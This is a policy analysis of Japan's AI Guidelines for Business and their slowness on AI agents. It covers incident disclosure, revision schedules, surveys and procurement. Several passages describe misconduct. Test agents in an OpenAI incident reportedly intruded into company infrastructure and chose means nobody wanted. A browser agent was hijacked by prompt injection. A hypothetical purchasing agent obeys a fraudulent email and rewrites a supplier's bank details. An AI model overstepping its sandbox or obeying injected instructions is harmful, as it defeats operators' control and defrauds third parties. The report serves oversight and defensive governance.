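Voluntary rules are weakest when an incident is investigated. OpenAI let three outside investigators work on its premises for six days in total and gave them over a thousand transcripts. But it also set the scope, excluding the earlier incidents during training and the later intrusion into its own infrastructure, and it could remove non-public information from the report. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models. It stated that, apart from the redactions it marked, OpenAI had removed nothing important to its conclusions. The investigators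 also said they worried that their report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future, and that this affected some of their drafting decisions.

Their position resembles the problem Habuka described, in which the companies that disclose most attract most of the criticism. An investigator with a legal right of access would not have to worry about being invited back. In a comment on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* on the online forum LessWrong, a reader argued that the law should require companies to submit to an investigation when an incident is severe enough. This is only one reader's opinion, but in the study group's own example of a self-driving bus, an operator that refuses to cooperate similarly faces prosecution.

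METR has also called for independent investigations into the root causes of such incidents. It accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. If so, officials who revise guidelines once a year could incorporate the findings of one investigation at a time, if the investigators are allowed to publish them.

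### Incidents and disclosure in ordinary use

There is less evidence from ordinary products. Staufer and colleagues found known incidents or reported security concerns for eight of the 30 agents they studied. For two of the five browser agents, these included vulnerability to prompt injection, in which someone hides text in a web page or document and the agent treats it as an instruction. In 2025, for instance, security researchers showed that an attacker could use a web page to give commands to Comet, Perplexity's browser agent.

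The figure of eight in 30 counts products, not failures per task, so it is not an accident rate. It also combines actual incidents with weaknesses that researchers reported, whether or not anyone had been harmed. To learn how often agents go wrong, a ministry would need to know how many tasks they carry out, how many fail and how much damage the failures do. This information is split between developers and their customers.

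Developers publish too little to fill the gap. The Index covers eight items on safety and evaluation for each of 30 agents, and found no public information for 135 of the 240 items. Developers of 25 agents disclosed no results from their own safety tests, and only four agents had a safety report about the agent itself. For the others, a buyer has to rely on tests of the underlying model, which may miss problems that appear once the model has tools, memory and access to a company's files. Business agents, which companies are most likely to connect to customer records, had the largest share of missing items, at 66 percent, compared with 44 percent for chat agents.

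A missing report does not prove that a developer skipped the test. Reporting also varies widely. Staufer and colleagues found all eight items for Anthropic's Claude Code, but only one each for the agents from Moonshot AI and Manus. Eighteen of the 30 agents had a scheme for outsiders to report security flaws, the kind of voluntary arrangement that agile governance needs. But a year earlier, *The AI Agent Index* (Casper, Bailey and colleagues, 2025) had found that developers disclosed much about what their agents could do and little about safety. The two indexes cover different products, so they do not measure a trend, but the gap remained in the later one. Staufer and colleagues conclude that voluntary reporting is insufficient and that structured requirements may be needed.

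### How far Japanese companies use agents

Most Japanese companies that use AI still use it for fairly simple tasks. IPA, the public agency that hosts AISI, surveyed companies between April and June 2026 and published the results in *DX Trends 2026* (2026). The survey found that 58 percent had introduced AI or were trying it out. Among companies that were using, trying or considering AI, more than 80 percent listed summarising, translating or proofreading as a use, and a similar share listed writing documents. Only 6 percent listed planning for production, logistics or services. IPA found that agent use was low in every department.

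MIC reports a higher figure for generative AI, with 86.4 percent of companies in its survey using it for at least one task, up from 55.2 percent a year earlier. MIC's figure is higher partly because it left out respondents who did not know their company's policy on generative AI. But the pattern is similar, with meeting minutes and emails the most common use. Of the Japanese respondents, 15.3 percent said that staff at their company had the technical means to build AI applications or agents, compared with 22.1 percent in the United States, 27.4 percent in Germany and 31.1 percent in China.

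An earlier MIC survey appears to show more advanced adoption, but it covered more than agents. In late 2025, 33 percent of 120 responses came from departments that developed, provided or used "advanced AI", and another 39 percent from departments considering it, according to the ministry's summary. The ministry counted agents together with systems that handle images and sound, AI that controls machines, and artificial general intelligence. It also surveyed only members of five industry associations, including the AI Governance Association, which Habuka heads, and these companies are probably keener on AI than most.

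Low adoption gives the ministries some time, because most Japanese companies have yet to connect agents to their most important systems. But it also leaves the ministries with little domestic experience to learn from, so much of their evidence on serious failures will have to come from abroad.

### The case that most failures are small

Defenders of Japan's approach can reply that the Hugging Face incident is a poor guide to ordinary risk. Most agents fail in small ways, such as misreading a receipt, booking the wrong room or sending a clumsy reply. Learning by revision works best on failures like these because they happen often, do little damage and are easy to fix. A company whose agent misreads forty receipts in a month can add a check and count the errors again the next month, but after a single disaster it has nothing to compare. On this view, strict rules written for rare disasters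 would burden thousands of harmless uses, and companies would learn more slowly because they would try less.

The figures on Japanese companies support much of this. If most of these companies use AI to summarise documents, most of their AI failures will be bad summaries. Even the weaknesses in browser agents partly fit the argument, since researchers found and publicly disclosed some of them.

But a company learns from small failures only if it keeps track of them. In MIC's survey, 29.1 percent of Japanese respondents said their company regularly evaluates AI products and services after introducing them, compared with 45.7 percent in the United States, 42.2 percent in Germany and 51.9 percent in China. IPA found that only 14.2 percent of companies using, trying or considering AI had risk management specific to it. Many Japanese companies therefore skip the step in which they would discover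 what went wrong, so the ministries can't learn about those failures from them.

Small failures can also have a common cause. Nearly all the agents in the Index depend on the GPT, Claude or Gemini families of models, so a fault in one of these could produce the same minor error in thousands of companies on the same day. Each company would see a small problem that it could correct, and only someone with reports from many companies would see how widespread it was.

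A harmless-looking failure may be an early sign of a serious one. In May, an OpenAI agent left a note where it should not have, and nobody was harmed. *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, written by one of the investigators in a personal capacity, called the attack a major warning shot and said it might be the last one. That may be too pessimistic, since OpenAI changed its practices in response. But the argument from small failures assumes that somebody will recognise the few that point to something worse, and OpenAI did not, even though it had the records and employed specialists in AI safety.

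## What Japan's guidelines ask of companies that build and use agents

A Japanese company that wants to avoid such mistakes with its own agents can consult version 1.2 of the AI Guidelines for Business, which contains plenty of sound advice on AI in general but rather little on agents. On 30 October 2026, the secretariat that prepares the revisions proposed a draft with more systematic measures and described version 1.2's material on agents as basic and unsystematic.

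### How the guidelines are built

The main text is 41 pages long in English and explains why companies should manage AI risks and what they should do about them. The appendices, which total more than 160 pages, explain how to do it. The whole document is organised around three roles. A developer builds an AI system, a provider turns it into a product or service, and a business user puts it to work. One company can have more than one role. For example, a retailer that builds an agent into its own stock system and uses it to reorder goods is probably both a provider and a business user.

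Ten principles apply to all three roles. MIC and METI's *Outline of "AI Guidelines for Business Ver1.2"* (2026) divides them into seven that each company should apply itself (human-centred use, safety, fairness, privacy, security, transparency and accountability) and three that it should pursue together with society (education, fair competition and innovation). Each role also has further tasks under some of the principles. Under safety, for example, the developer states the range of uses for which its system is safe, the provider keeps its product within that range, and the business user follows the provider's instructions. This division of tasks works only if each company passes on what it knows to the next.

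Under the guidelines, a company estimates how severe and how likely the harm could be, and takes measures in proportion. MIC and METI warn that taking too many measures could discourage companies from using AI or reduce its benefits. Matching measures to risk is reasonable for a document that has to cover both a translation tool and a self-driving car. But the company makes the estimate itself. If it thinks its agent is harmless, it will choose light measures and can believe in good faith that it has followed the guidelines.

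The appendices contain a list of 21 example risks, advice for management, a chapter for each role, notes on contracts, and an invented case in which a developer, a provider and a business user work through the guidelines together. They also include a worksheet for planning specific measures and a checklist that companies can use to get an overview of their own efforts. A company that starts with the checklist will probably learn little about agents, because the checklist summarises the main text.

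### What version 1.2 adds on agents

The law firm Ohebashi (2026) counts the provisions on agents and on physical AI, such as robots and self-driving cars, among the most significant changes in version 1.2. But the main text adds little more than the definition. The three chapters that list the tasks of developers, providers and business users do not mention agents.

The guidelines' appendices describe the risks of agents, which the law firm Kitahama summarises in *The "AI Guidelines for Business (Ver1.2)" for fiscal year 2025 were published* (2026). An agent may order goods or delete files by mistake. Because it takes in information from more places and connects to more outside systems, attackers have more ways in, and it may send internal data out of the company. Its complexity also makes faults harder to trace and repair. A footnote adds that systems made up of several agents could become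 uncontrollable as they connect with other AI over the internet.

The ministries are right to worry about these risks, but they describe them in general terms and place them in older categories. Their list of 21 risks has no separate entry for unintended action. They put the mistaken order and the deleted file under incorrect outputs, next to hallucinations (false statements presented as fact). That category fits an agent that misreads a price, but it fits the Hugging Face attack poorly, because many of those agents understood their situation well enough and chose a means that nobody wanted. A company that works through the list might therefore test whether its agent gets facts right, but not what it does when it cannot finish a task.

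The main measure is to have a person approve certain actions before the agent takes them, known as a human in the loop. The ministries ask companies to rank matters by importance to decide which need human judgment, and they give sample criteria. Kitahama stresses that companies are not being told to involve a person in every step, which would defeat the purpose of having an agent. The firm adds that a company could be legally liable for an accident if it knew of a serious risk and still let the agent act alone.

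In February 2026, one member of METI's expert panel suggested that the guidelines might mention least privilege, which means giving an agent only the access its task needs, and running agents in an isolated environment so that unexpected behaviour does less damage. The same member wondered whether such general security principles belonged in the guidelines at all, according to METI's minutes. The minutes of the panel's March meeting record a comment that the security passage went no further than "reasonable measures" and could mention isolation. They also record a request for a basic position on how to divide responsibility between an agent and the people around it.

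The main text that the ministries published at the end of March 2026 includes neither least privilege nor isolation. It still asks companies to take "reasonable measures based on the technological level at the time". A footnote refers developers and providers to separate MIC guidelines, also from March 2026, that give examples of technical security measures. The closest the main text comes to least privilege is asking providers to restrict access to personal data, which would protect a customer's address but would not limit an agent's ability to make payments.

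There were reasons to keep the guidelines general. According to METI and MIC's paper on the changes, members of the ministries' panels wanted specific risks and measures for each kind of company, but they also worried about the guidelines' growing length. Local governments and small companies just starting with AI governance have to be able to use them too, and a city office with one person in charge of AI is unlikely to read 200 pages or more.

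The main text includes more specific advice for developers of the most advanced systems, in a code of conduct that the G7 countries endorsed in October 2023. Under the code, these developers should test whether models have offensive cyber capabilities or can copy themselves, run such tests in secure environments, and share information about incidents. These provisions are much more relevant to what went wrong at OpenAI than anything in the passages on agents. However, OpenAI already meant to keep its test agents isolated, so advice to use a secure environment would not have helped much. The company needed to know how to detect that the environment was no longer secure.

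### A purchasing agent under version 1.2

Suppose a manufacturer uses an agent to buy parts. A software company sells the agent, which runs on another company's model. The agent reads the purchasing department's email, looks up prices and bank details in a supplier database, and places orders. In an April 2026 report, Matsushita of the Japanese non-profit JIPDEC includes completing a purchase among the tasks that people can now entrust to an agent.

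A fraudulent email that appears to come from a regular supplier offers a manufacturer a discount on 5,000 valves if it orders by noon. The email also gives a new bank account for all future payments. The manufacturer's AI agent places the order and enters the new account in the database.

The model developer should have thought about this kind of problem early. MIC and METI ask developers to reduce risks with technical safeguards, keep up with new methods of attack and tell providers about foreseeable dangers. If the developer had tested the model only on trustworthy documents, it should have said so. But the developer's chapter doesn't mention instructions that arrive in someone else's email.

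The software company has more to do, because it decided to connect the model to an inbox and a database. As the provider, it should check how its customers' circumstances differ from those the developer expected, design the product with security in mind, document how the system works and deal with vulnerabilities. It should also tell customers about incidents, so if the same fraud had succeeded against another customer the week before, the manufacturer should have heard about it.

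The manufacturer's tasks fit an agent least well. The guidelines ask it, as the business user, to enter data it knows to be accurate and to consider the risks before using the AI's output. Both tasks are written for a person who types something in and reads what comes out. Here a stranger supplied the input, and the output was an order the agent had already sent. The manufacturer could conscientiously follow the chapter for business users without considering either problem. The request in the appendices to rank decisions by importance would help more, if someone at the manufacturer had read it.

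All three companies should also keep logs, as far as is practical, and use contracts to settle who is responsible for what. With logs, the manufacturer could find out when the agent changed the account and which email it relied on. MIC and METI note that the points to negotiate differ between contracts for using a general-purpose AI service, adapting one and developing a new one. A manufacturer that commissions a product can ask for particular safeguards, but one that subscribes to a standard service will usually have to accept the provider's terms.

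The guidelines leave much to the companies' judgment. The manufacturer could require approval for orders above ¥50,000 or above ¥5 million and, either way, say that it had ranked its decisions by importance. The software company has no instructions on whether the agent should be able to edit bank details by default. The only provision covering the real supplier, whose next payment will go to a fraudster, is a general request that business users try to spare people outside the business unexpected disadvantages. Kitahama points out that lawyers disagree on whether the manufacturer is bound by the contract if the agent orders something from a genuine supplier without authority.

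### The draft of October 2026

The October draft sorts measures for agents into six groups and assigns tasks in them to developers, providers and business users. These groups fit the purchasing agent far better than the general principles do. The table below applies each group to that agent and compares it with the closest passage in the main text of version 1.2.

| Group in the October draft | A question it raises for the purchasing agent | Nearest passage in version 1.2 |
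|---|---|---|
| Permissions and misuse | Can the agent change a supplier's bank details, or only read them? | Providers restrict access to personal data |
| Control of autonomous action | Which orders wait for a person, and who can stop the agent? | People can control the AI as necessary |
| Integrity of learned and remembered information | Does the agent still remember the false account after someone corrects the database? | Business users enter accurate data |
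| Links to outside services and other agents | What if the supplier's own agent answers the emails? | Companies check the connections between systems |
| Safety | Could a wrong part make the finished product dangerous? | Companies avoid harm to people, property and the environment |
| Over-reliance | Does the buyer read each order or approve them all unread? | Companies guard against excessive trust in automated systems |

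The third group is probably the most useful addition. An agent with a memory can store the false bank account and use it for every payment to that supplier, long after the original email is out of view. The request for accurate data in version 1.2 applies to what people enter, and the manufacturer's staff entered nothing.

The last group also matters because human approval is the main safeguard in version 1.2. If the agent asks a buyer to approve 100 orders a day, the buyer will soon stop reading them. In the main text, the ministries warn against this tendency, which they call automation bias, and suggest that people think through their own reasons before approving an AI's judgment. That is good advice for one important decision, but for 100 small ones it would be better to require fewer approvals and keep them for unusual orders, such as the first payment to a new account.

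Assigning tasks by role addresses another weakness, which is that no single company controls every safeguard. Only the software company can build a setting that stops the agent from editing bank details. The manufacturer knows which employees may approve a payment, and the developer can train the model to be less likely to follow instructions in incoming mail. If the setting does not exist, the manufacturer cannot make up for it by being careful. With a list of tasks for each role, the manufacturer would at least know what to ask for before it signs a contract.

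Roles are not always clear. Members of the panels questioned whether the three categories still reflected reality, and the ministries responded in version 1.2 by noting that roles may shift as AI systems become more varied. If the manufacturer's own IT staff connect the agent to the accounting system, they have arguably done a provider's work. They would then also have to read the provider's tasks, which they may not realise.

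The ministries would have to correct such specific advice often, since the way agents store memories or communicate with each other may change within a year. Even so, advice that needs frequent correction would be better than the current guidance, which is too general to be wrong.

Even in final form, these measures would be voluntary. The software company could read them and still leave bank-detail editing switched on because the feature is popular. The manufacturer could object only if its contract gave it grounds, and the supplier has no contract with the software company.

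### The government's rules for its own agents

Ministries have less choice when they use agents themselves, because they have to follow a procurement guideline from June 2026 and the rules for a trial of agents that began in October 2026 on Gennai, the Digital Agency's AI platform for government staff. The AI Guidelines for Business also cover public bodies, but MIC and METI note that a government or municipality acting as a provider or business user may need a different approach from a private company.

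The main difference is that the government can require ministries to comply. A ministry that skips a required risk assessment has broken a rule, and the government can tell it to stop. This takes no new law, because the government is instructing its own staff. The procurement guideline of May 2025 already worked this way.

Private buyers could benefit from these rules too. If ministries refused to buy the purchasing agent until the software company removed the agent's ability to edit bank details, the company might make the same change for all its customers, since maintaining two versions costs money.

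A trial also lets the government limit what agents do while it finds out how they fail. It decides which staff take part and which systems the agents can reach, and it does not have to wait for a company to volunteer information about mistakes. The government is practising agile governance under easier conditions than it can offer anyone else, because it writes the rules, runs the platform and employs the users.

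These rules are binding only within the national government. An official who breaks them normally answers to the ministry, and a member of the public harmed by an agent would still have to rely on general law. For local governments, MIC has published a handbook on introducing AI, last revised in December 2025, which covers matters such as confidential information and staff training. A city that bought the purchasing agent would therefore choose its own safeguards, much as the manufacturer does.

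## How quickly the guidelines are revised, and by whom

More specific advice on agents was drafted in October 2026, but companies will have to wait for it until late March 2027, when MIC and METI plan to publish the next version of the guidelines. That will be the fifth version in just under three years. Few legislatures work that fast, but companies have been selling agents for most of that time.

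### The versions so far

The dates below come from Nihon Jiji Shimbun's *AI Guidelines for Business to Be Updated Next March* (2026).

| Version | Date | Main changes | On agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 19 April 2024 | Merges three earlier sets of guidelines | No definition |
| 1.01 | 22 November 2024 | Brings the text up to date | No definition |
| 1.1 | 28 March 2025 | Adds AI that handles images and sound as well as text; updates the advice on contracts | Agents appear as a source of efficiency |
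| 1.2 | 31 March 2026 | Clarifies the three roles and terms such as "data"; adds physical AI | First definition, with risks and some measures |
| Next | Late March 2027 (planned) | Shorter introduction; company case studies move to a separate volume | Measures in six groups, divided by role |

The law firm Anderson Mori & Tomotsune, in its account of version 1.1, mentions agents only for their expected productivity gains. The ministries had already received a request to cover agents, which they called the latest trend. They listed the request in their March 2025 paper on that version but left the subject for the following year.

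The gaps between versions were seven, four and twelve months, and the next will be about twelve, so the ministries have slowed down while agents were spreading. During the work on version 1.2, the secretariat decided against a mid-year update and saved all its changes for March, the end of the Japanese fiscal year, although nothing required it to. In July 2025, a METI official said that the ministries revised the guidelines about once or twice a year, with no fixed schedule.

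The government has moved faster with its AI Basic Plan, which sets out national policy under the AI Promotion Act. The cabinet adopted the first plan on 23 December 2025. About six months later, the government released a draft revision because AI was advancing quickly, according to Japan Herald's *Japan to enhance global cooperation on AI risks*. The drafters had in mind cyberattacks that exploit advanced models such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos. The cabinet adopted the second plan on 14 July 2026, less than seven months after the first.

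The comparison is not entirely fair, because the plan mainly directs the government's own work, while a new version of the guidelines prompts companies to review their internal rules. Still, if the government can reopen a cabinet decision because of a new kind of model, it can presumably reopen a voluntary guideline.

### How the ministries produced version 1.2

Two panels of outside experts work on the guidelines in parallel. MIC runs the larger one, the AI Governance Study Group, under a parent conference that approves the result, and METI runs the other. Officials from both ministries and AISI prepare the drafts, with the consultancy PwC as a contractor.

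Work on version 1.2 became public on 30 September 2025, when MIC listed agents as a possible subject in *Proposed Issues for the Fiscal 2025 Update* (2025). In the second half of October, the secretariat asked panel members for written opinions, which it sorted into issues for MIC's study group to discuss on 2 December. MIC's group considered draft wording on 16 February 2026, and METI's panel met on 10 February and 5 March.

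On 12 March, MIC's study group and the parent conference met online for 90 minutes to approve the new version. The members left the final text to their two chairs, Osamu Sudo and Susumu Hirano, according to MIC's *Summary of the Joint Meeting* (2026). The ministries published the new version 19 days after the meeting.

The whole process took six months, which is reasonable for a document of more than 200 pages. The gap between revisions is harder to explain. MIC produced its first list of issues six months after version 1.1 appeared, and its study group began reviewing version 1.2 seven months after publication. Officials may well prepare in between, and in 2026 they added a working group on AI risks. But a company that discovers a new kind of failure in May has to wait until autumn for the panel to start discussing the next text.

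The fixed March date also means that a small delay can postpone a change by a year. On 10 February, the METI panel member who wanted to put off defining agents explained that the OECD, the intergovernmental economic organisation, was still working on its own definitions. The OECD published a report on the subject that month. Hiroshi Nakagawa, a member of MIC's group, recommended the report on 12 March as a source for the following year's work. By then the ministries had decided to give agentic AI, meaning systems of several agents, little more than a footnote and return to it in a later edition. The report will therefore not shape the guidelines for another year, although it came out several weeks before version 1.2.

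METI's guidance on civil liability came out in April, just too late for version 1.2. That version also has no section on AI that writes computer code. One member of METI's panel called this the most closely watched kind of AI of recent months and asked for a section on it, in the next fiscal year if necessary.

Sudo told the March meeting that agentic AI would probably require a full-scale response before the end of 2026, but the next version of the guidelines is not due until three months after that.

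### Who takes part

MIC and METI say they developed the guidelines with many stakeholders, "rather than having the government take the initiative alone". They report consulting about 100 experts from companies, research and civil society.

MIC's membership list of August 2026 shows that 16 of the main panel's 32 members are academics or other researchers, 11 work for companies, two are lawyers and one represents the AI Governance Association, the industry group that Habuka heads. The remaining two come from Shufuren, a federation of consumer groups, and a small group concerned with older people and technology. *Members of the Ninth AI Guidelines for Business Study Group* (2026) lists 16 members on METI's panel in March 2026, including two from consumer groups. Consumer and citizens' groups therefore hold four of the two panels' 48 seats.

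The 11 company members all come from technology or telecommunications firms, including Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Facebook's Japanese arm. None comes from OpenAI or Anthropic, whose models run many of the best-known agents. The main panel has nobody from a bank, a hospital, a local government or a trade union.

The lack of ordinary business users may partly explain why the advice for them is so thin. An MIC official conceded at the March meeting that this material was incomplete in places and vague in others. In October, the secretariat added that the case studies leaned towards technology companies and AI developers and providers.

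MIC publishes most of the papers and names the speakers in its minutes, so outsiders can see when a member disagrees with the secretariat. METI's minutes omit the names. MIC's operating rules make meetings public in principle, except where the chair thinks openness could harm someone's rights or the public interest.

For the meeting of 30 October 2026, however, MIC let only members see two papers, the proposed changes to the list of risks and the new introduction. Withholding the introduction does little harm. The list of risks matters more, because people outside the panel are the most likely to notice a missing risk, and version 1.2 has no separate entry for an agent that deliberately does something nobody wanted.

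The public has also lost a formal opportunity to comment. Before version 1.0, the ministries took public comments from 20 January to 19 February 2024. They still list public comments among their methods in the official outline of version 1.2, but the secretariat's timetable for that version includes no comment period.

The ministries' process is only partly "multistakeholder". Their panels are broader than METI's original study group on agile governance, which had no member from a consumer organisation, and the members do argue with officials. In February, for instance, a METI panel member worried that companies using agents would increasingly be unable to explain to customers what the agent had done and why. But companies that sell AI have far more seats than the people it may harm, who cannot read the draft list of risks or formally comment on it.

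### How long agents waited for guidance

The agent market has no clear starting date. Salesforce put Agentforce, its platform for business agents, on general sale in October 2024. In January 2025 OpenAI released Operator, which used a web browser for subscribers to its most expensive plan. Operator is probably the better starting point, because it was a general-purpose product that individuals could buy.

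The ministries took 14 months from Operator's release to publish a definition of an agent, and will have taken 26 months to publish systematic measures for each role. Counting from Agentforce's release adds three months to both figures. The delays are 12 and 24 months if counted from March 2025, when the ministries put the request to cover agents in writing.

Companies had some advice before 2027. In the appendices to version 1.2, the ministries suggest that providers limit the tools an agent can connect to and that business users regularly review what it has done. The October draft would bring these suggestions together.

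### What the delay means when AI improves quickly

A year's delay matters more when the technology changes quickly. If an AI capability doubles every *d* months and a rule arrives *L* months late, the capability grows by a factor of 2^(*L*/*d*) during the delay.

In November 2026, METR reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* that its main measure, the time horizon, was doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, the time horizon would grow roughly tenfold during a 12-month delay and about a hundredfold during a 24-month delay.

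These results depend heavily on the doubling time. *METR time horizons now 10x year*, an online analysis from early 2026, puts growth before 2024 at only about threefold a year, or a doubling every 7.6 months.

| Delay | Growth if capability doubles every 3.6 months | Growth if it doubles every 7.6 months |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 3 times | 1.7 times |
| 12 months | 10 times | 3 times |
| 24 months | 100 times | 9 times |

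The same analysis predicted that progress would return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027. METR's November figure is still about tenfold growth a year, so the slowdown had not begun by then. At that rate, a mid-year update would help a great deal, because capability would grow about threefold between versions instead of tenfold.

A time horizon measures the length of the tasks that a model can complete. Fox's *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* describes how researchers time human experts on a range of tasks, estimate how a model's chance of success falls as the tasks take people longer, and find the task length at which that chance falls to a chosen level, usually 50 percent. A model with a two-hour horizon succeeds about half the time on tasks that take an expert two hours, though the model itself may need only a few minutes.

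When version 1.1 appeared in March 2025, the longest horizon was about an hour. By November 2026, public models reached up to 27 hours on a newer, harder set of tasks. METR needed new tasks because most of the ones used in its original calculation took people eight hours or less, according to its *February 2026 progress report*.

None of this measures risk. The tasks mostly involve software, and Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* cautions that progress may not have sped up as much on work that is harder to check. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* notes that people often share METR's results to suggest AI may soon replace many knowledge workers, although the benchmark compares models with people on software engineering.

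More importantly, the harm an agent can do depends on what a company lets it access. A weak agent that can send payments may cost its owner more than a strong one that can only read a product catalogue. A better model may reduce some risks, because it misreads fewer invoices. But people tend to give a more capable agent longer jobs and watch it less closely, so a mistake in the second hour may go unnoticed until the twentieth. Tenfold growth therefore means that companies may use officials' advice for agents doing an hour's work on agents that do a day's work, though the danger won't necessarily grow tenfold.

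### Whether good principles go out of date

Defenders of the yearly calendar can reasonably reply that the ministries need to state sound principles only once, and can leave companies to apply them to each new product. For example, security engineers worked out the principle of least privilege in the 1970s, and it applies as well to an agent with a 27-hour horizon as to one with a one-hour horizon. If the purchasing agent cannot edit bank details, it doesn't matter much how capable the next model is.

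The ministries' revisions only partly support this. In version 1.1, the ministries presented retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which an AI system looks up documents and uses them in its answer, as a way to counter bias. They placed this advice in the part for developers. A year later, in version 1.2, they withdrew the claim about bias because looking things up in a biased database does not remove the bias. They also moved the advice to the part for providers, because a provider normally sets RAG up.

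The corrected version still had gaps before it came out. At METI's meeting on 5 March, a member pointed out that a provider sometimes hires a developer to build the RAG system. A week later, Nakagawa told MIC's meeting that many business users want to build their own, in some cases because they don't fully trust the provider. Developers, providers and business users could therefore all end up building RAG systems, a job the ministries had just assigned to only one of them.

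The principle behind the advice, that companies should watch for bias in their data, still holds, but the technical claim and the decision about who should act on it went out of date. The same will probably happen with agents. The principle of least privilege will last, but the October draft's division of tasks between the three roles depends on how companies currently build agents. Companies need the ministries' guidance on those tasks most, and it is also the guidance least suited to a yearly revision schedule.

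Some principles may also become outdated, including the principle that a person should approve important actions. A member of METI's panel warned in March that human involvement does not always reduce risk and can remove the benefit of using AI. The member wanted the panel to work out in the following year when a person is needed. The answer is likely to change as agents take on more work than anyone can check.

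### Singapore's faster calendar

Singapore also relies on voluntary guidance for agents, which makes it a useful test of whether soft law itself is slow. On 22 January 2026, its digital ministry announced a separate framework for agentic AI, written by a government agency, the Infocomm Media Development Authority. The announcement, *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), described the framework as the first comprehensive guide of its kind for businesses.

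The agency published an update four months later, on 20 May. After collecting feedback from industry, it added case studies and advice on multi-agent systems, third-party agents, and automation bias, according to Baker McKenzie's *Singapore IMDA updates Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). In Japan, the secretariat was still asking panel members in October whether the next version should cover multi-agent systems. If it does, the advice will appear ten months after Singapore's.

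Singapore published its first framework 12 months after OpenAI released Operator, whereas Japan's systematic measures will come 26 months after it. Singapore probably spent much of that time learning how agents behave and deciding what to recommend, which any government would have to do. Japan's additional 14 months have more to do with its March deadline and its decision to cover agents inside one long document about all AI. These dates show only how fast each government published its advice. Singapore's framework may be no better than Japan's, and companies there may be no more willing to follow it.

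The ministries could publish a short supplement on agents whenever they have something useful to add, without revising the whole of Japan's guidelines every four months. It makes sense to keep the main text stable because companies use it to write internal rules and contracts, so each new version creates work, and many readers already find the document too long. The ministries already plan to move the company case studies into a separate volume, and in October the secretariat asked members whether the new measures should have their own chapter.

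A faster supplement could also help the government. The Digital Agency is drafting rules on agents for ministries and will consider adopting the agent provisions from the business guidelines once MIC and METI have revised those guidelines. If the provisions arrive late, officials who buy and use agents may have to wait too.

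## How far companies follow voluntary rules

Revising the guidelines faster would achieve little if companies ignored them, so MIC has surveyed companies twice to check. In late 2025, 81 percent of respondents knew about the guidelines and 46 percent had used them. These figures may overstate how far companies in general follow the guidelines, because MIC surveyed the companies most likely to care about AI governance and counted anything from rewriting a company's rules to reading the text through with colleagues as "use".

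### The two surveys

MIC ran the second survey online among members of five industry associations between 15 October and 7 November 2025. More than half of the responses came from business users of AI, according to the ministry's summary. The baseline is a smaller survey from October 2024, and MIC published its full results.

| | October 2024 | October–November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Industry associations | 3 | 5 |
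| Responses | 80, from 70 companies | 120, from 112 companies |
| Knew about the guidelines | 79% | 81% |
| Shared or used them across the company | 19% | 35% |
| Had used them in their work | 40% | 46% |

To measure use, MIC asked whether the respondent's department had ever used the guidelines in its work on AI governance. A respondent whose department had consulted them once, a year earlier, could truthfully answer yes.

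The rise in use from 40 to 46 percent means little by itself. With samples this small, the margin of error on the difference would be about 14 points either way, even if MIC had picked the companies at random.

In 2024 Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications (MIC) chose three associations to survey. It already had ties with all three, and many of their members developed, provided or used AI. IT and communications companies supplied 61 percent of the responses. People who have never heard of the guidelines are also less likely to fill in a questionnaire about them. MIC's summary of the second survey gives no response rate, so it is unclear how many members did not respond.

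Company-wide sharing rose from 19 to 35 percent, more than chance would normally produce. But MIC also changed whom it asked, adding two associations in 2025. One was the AI Governance Association, whose members joined because they are interested in the subject. They could account for much of the increase.

IPA's 2026 survey is a useful check because it was not limited to these associations. It found that only about one in seven companies interested in AI had risk management specific to AI. Having such risk management is different from using the guidelines, but it would be surprising if nearly half of these companies had used them.

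Better figures may come soon. On 7 October 2026 the ministries began a wider survey, which covers local governments, 14 associations under MIC and 18 under METI, according to Nihon Jiji Shimbun. They had not released results when MIC's panel met on 30 October. Lower figures wouldn't necessarily mean that companies have lost interest, because the new survey covers a less specialised group.

### What companies do with the guidelines

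Thirty-two respondents had used the guidelines in 2024. Of these, 24 had written or updated internal rules, 14 had shared the guidelines inside the company as something to follow, and 6 had told group or partner companies about them. Only one had cited them in an agreement with an outside party.

Companies described similar uses in 2025. One had added items from the guidelines to its information security risk assessment. Another goes through the text with staff at the start of each development project. A third reviews its internal checklist and AI governance whenever the ministries publish a new version.

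That last company does what agile governance needs, since a revised guideline has no effect until a company revises its own rules. But one respondent in 2024 complained about the effort of keeping company rules consistent with a document that keeps changing. If the ministries revise their advice on agents more often, they will have to make it easy to see what is new.

None of this shows that any AI system became safer. MIC asked companies to describe their measures against the risks they considered most important, but nobody tested whether those measures worked. The companies' priorities were also those of chatbot users. When MIC let respondents choose up to five concerns, 67 picked security, 59 false information and 48 privacy. Only 18 picked human involvement in decisions, which is the guidelines' main safeguard for agents. However, MIC listed this option under fairness, so some respondents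 may not have connected it with agents.

Companies use the practical tools in the appendices much less. In 2024 only 9 percent of respondents had used the checklist or the worksheet, and 46 percent did not know they existed. Some respondents found the questions too vague to tell how much a company had to do to answer yes.

The March 2026 checklist has the same problem. Its nine general questions include whether the company ensures that AI does not harm people's lives, property or surroundings, and whether it protects privacy. The manufacturer with the purchasing agent could quickly tick every box and still let the agent change suppliers' bank details.

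### Purchasing, contracts and courts

Voluntary rules have more effect when others make them a condition of doing business. The Japanese government does this through its procurement guideline of June 2026, which binds officials but not vendors. Officials use one check sheet to write the specification for a generative AI system and another to consider what belongs in the contract. When they compare bids on quality as well as price, they can award points for meeting these requirements.

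Officials must still check whether the terms of a service sold on standard terms conflict with the sheets. If the ministry needs stronger commitments, they should consider negotiating a separate contract.

However, officials can drop requirements that do not suit a project, and according to the guideline, applying all of them to a small trial may be excessive. This flexibility is sensible for a tool that searches old documents, but it means a vendor cannot assume every ministry will ask for the same safeguards.

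The guideline is also weakest on agents. It sets detailed requirements for systems that take in text or speech and produce text, images or speech. For agents, it requires ministries to keep an overview of their use and report serious problems, but it sets few specific safeguards. One exception is that a ministry whose staff can build their own agents on a platform must either restrict agents that carry out tasks without anyone judging their output or require staff to report them before use. In the guideline's example, a system that answers emails without a human check counts as high risk.

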